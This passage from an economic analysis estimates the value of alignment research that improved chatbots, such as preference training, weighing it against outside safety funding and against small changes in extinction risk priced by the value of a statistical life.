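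The surplus figures come from surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The high one uses the average value users put on AI, and the low one uses the median, which understates a total. Nobody has measured the shares. The times are loosely based on Christiano's and Habryka's guesses, which ranged from 1 to 16 weeks, of how much ChatGPT sped up AI. Those guesses don't cover product improvements, which could have arrived a year or more early without bringing powerful AI forward by nearly as much.

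The high case is about 600 times the low one. Changing one input at a time shows where the gap comes from:

| Change to the high case | Counted benefit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Time falls from 3 months to 1 week | $0.7 billion | 13 times |
| Surplus falls from $183 billion to $16 billion | $0.8 billion | 11 times |
| Share falls from 20% to 5% | $2.3 billion | 4 times |

The estimate depends most on how much sooner the research brought about the improvement, and almost as much on surplus. Better surveys could narrow the range for surplus, but nobody can observe when a company would have made the improvement without the research. The range for time could easily be wider than the one in the table. If the research brought the improvement forward by a full year, the high case would be $37 billion.

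Kirk and colleagues' experiment provides a rough check on the share. Based on participants' bids, an extra round of preference training would be worth $2 billion to $2.6 billion a year to American users, a little over 1% of $183 billion. Getting that improvement three months early would be worth $500 million to $650 million, and getting it a week early about $40 million to $50 million. A first round of preference training probably adds more, but 20% is still a generous assumption for any single technique.

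The estimate should also use the surplus from the period in which users had the improvement early. In December 2024, a smaller survey of 502 people by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a median value of only $0.52 a month. With about 95 million users at the time, the low-case method gives a surplus of about $0.6 billion a year, compared with $16 billion in 2026. The average value was already much higher than the median in 2024, as Collis estimated a total of $97 billion for that year. The surplus was presumably smaller still when InstructGPT came out in 2022. RLHF may have had a long lead over the alternatives, but few people used chatbots during that time. Research today reaches far more users but probably has a shorter lead, so it would be a mistake to combine the long lead of 2022 with the surplus of 2026.

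The formula assumes that the research brought forward one improvement. The benefit would be larger if the research also brought forward everything built on that improvement. The yearly surplus rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026. If AI products had been three months further along throughout that year, users would have gained about $17 billion, nearly twice the high case. But research that moved the whole industry forward by three months would probably have brought dangerous AI forward too, so anyone who claims the larger benefit also has to accept a larger speed-up.

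### Gains that don't make people better off

Some of what users value, such as flattery, doesn't improve their lives. The sum can allow for this with a fourth factor, w, the fraction of the measured gain that really makes people better off:

counted benefit = yearly user surplus × share × years brought forward × w

If w is 0.5, the high case falls from about $9 billion to $4.6 billion. The right w is the one for the improvement the research made, which may differ from the w for AI as a whole. Suppose half of the 20% share comes from fewer false answers, with w = 1, and half from a warmer tone, with w = 0.2. The average w is then 0.6, and the benefit is about $5.5 billion.

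The factor can be negative if an improvement makes people worse off even though they value it more. It can also exceed 1, because users undervalue accuracy when they don't notice false answers.

This discount matters little compared with the other inputs unless w is close to zero or negative. Halving the benefit is a small change in a range that spans a factor of 600. But if the research mainly made chatbots more flattering, w could be negative, which would turn the benefit into a harm. No plausible change to the other three inputs would do that.

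### What outside funders spend

AI companies did much of the alignment work that improved products, and they had commercial reasons to pay for it. Spending by outside funders is a better guide to what society pays for safety research that companies might not do.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders. Its figures add up to roughly $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The figures cover all AI safety work, including policy and training for newcomers. More than half of the total comes from Coefficient Giving.

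Alignment research accounts for only part of this. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's work on preference training for language. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) used a narrower measure and put the combined 2025 spending of all 11 major US safety organisations at $133 million.

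The high case is about 16 times what outside funders spent in 2025, while the low case is about 3% of it. Another way to compare them is to ask how much sooner a year's research would have to deliver its improvements for users' gains alone to cover the cost:

| Outside spending to cover | With the high surplus and share | With the low surplus and share |
|---|---|---|
| $133 million (11 US organisations, 2025) | 1.3 days | 2 months |
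| $0.55 billion (listed funders, 2025) | 5.5 days | 8 months |
| $1.8 billion (listed funders, 2026) | 18 days | 27 months |

Under the high assumptions, the research would easily pay for itself. But that requires crediting it with a fifth of all the value Americans get from AI, and most outside funding goes to work that isn't meant to improve current products. For example, a grant for research on how to verify an AI treaty may be excellent even if it does nothing for chatbot users.

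### How much risk would cancel the benefit

Comparing users' gains with a change in existential risk requires putting a money value on the risk. Governments already do this when they decide whether a safer road is worth its cost. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not what a person's life is worth.

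*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarises a paper in which Charles Jones of Stanford applies this method to AI. Jones values a life at about $10 million, which implies that a person would be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. He finds that very large spending on AI safety is justified even if only people now living matter.

The same value can be applied to a much smaller risk. Counting only the roughly 340 million people now living in the United States, a one-in-a-million change in the chance that everyone dies is worth:

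340 million × $10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $3.4 billion

The high case of about $9 billion is therefore worth as much as a 2.7-in-a-million change in extinction risk. If the research raised that risk by more than this, it would do present Americans more harm than good, even with the most generous inputs. In the low case, the threshold is 4.5 in a billion.

Official values of a statistical life have gone up. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives $11.8 million for 2021 and $14.2 million for 2025. But the danger may be some years away, and government analysts give less weight to later benefits. The usual federal discount rates are 3% and 7% a year. They come from 2003 guidance that the government replaced in 2023 and reinstated in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final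 Circular A-4*.

| Value of a statistical life | Discount | Value of a one-in-a-million change | Rise in risk that cancels the high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | none | $3.4 billion | 2.7 in a million |
| $14.2 million | none | $4.8 billion | 1.9 in a million |
| $14.2 million | 3% a year for ten years | $3.6 billion | 2.5 in a million |
| $14.2 million | 7% a year for ten years | $2.5 billion | 3.7 in a million |

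The higher value and the discount roughly cancel, so $10 million without a discount is a reasonable shortcut. Including other countries would raise both the benefit and the expected harm. Everyone in the world would be exposed to the catastrophe, but many people don't use AI, so an even smaller rise in risk would probably offset the benefit.

A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post objected that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than the $10 million used for an American life. This doesn't affect the comparison above, because nobody can send chatbot users' gains to a charity, and $10 million reflects how Americans themselves trade money against risk. But it matters to donors, who could fund those charities instead. At $10 million each, $9 billion is worth about 900 American lives. The $0.55 billion that outside funders spent in 2025 would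 save about 110,000 lives at $5,000 each, if charities could use that much money equally well. For a donor with that alternative, even the high case wouldn't justify the grant unless the research also reduced existential risk.

### When the everyday benefits matter

Whether the everyday benefits are large or small compared with the effect on risk depends on how much the research changes the risk:

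| Change in the chance that everyone dies | Value to present Americans | High-case benefit compared with this | Low-case benefit compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | 3% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | $3.4 billion | 2.7 times as large | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | $34 million | 270 times as large | 45% |
| 1 in a billion | $3.4 million | 2,700 times as large | 4.5 times as large |

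The first row shows the reduction in risk that Lewis assumed a billion dollars a year would buy. Anyone who expects alignment research to reduce risk that much can ignore the everyday benefits, even when counting only people alive today. But if a project makes chatbots much better and has almost no effect on existential risk, nearly all of its value comes from the better chatbots, and an evaluator should judge it as a product improvement.

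The same numbers apply when research increases risk by speeding up AI. Suppose each year of lost preparation raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point. A speed-up of about two and a half hours would then raise the risk by about three in a million, enough to cancel the benefit in the high case. If a lost year adds only a hundredth of a percentage point, the speed-up would have to be about ten days, which is within Christiano's range of one to four weeks for the speed-up from ChatGPT as a whole. The research may also make AI safer in ways that outweigh the lost time, so the comparison depends on the net change in risk, which nobody can measure at this scale.

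Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, faced a similar problem when he weighed the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered pandemics. He found that faster science was worth it if the new dangers killed fewer than about 0.15% of people a year and couldn't end civilisation. When he included the possibility that civilisation could end, the answer depended on whose forecasts he used. In a forecasting tournament, subject experts estimated annual extinction risks about 140 times as high as those estimated by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

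With the experts' forecasts, one version of Clancy's model implies that speeding up science is a mistake if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. People who take a short view can fall on either side of that threshold. Thorstad's pessimistic future is above it, at four centuries, while the people in Lewis's calculation are below it, with an average of 32.5 years left. With the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, faster science would be worthwhile in both cases.
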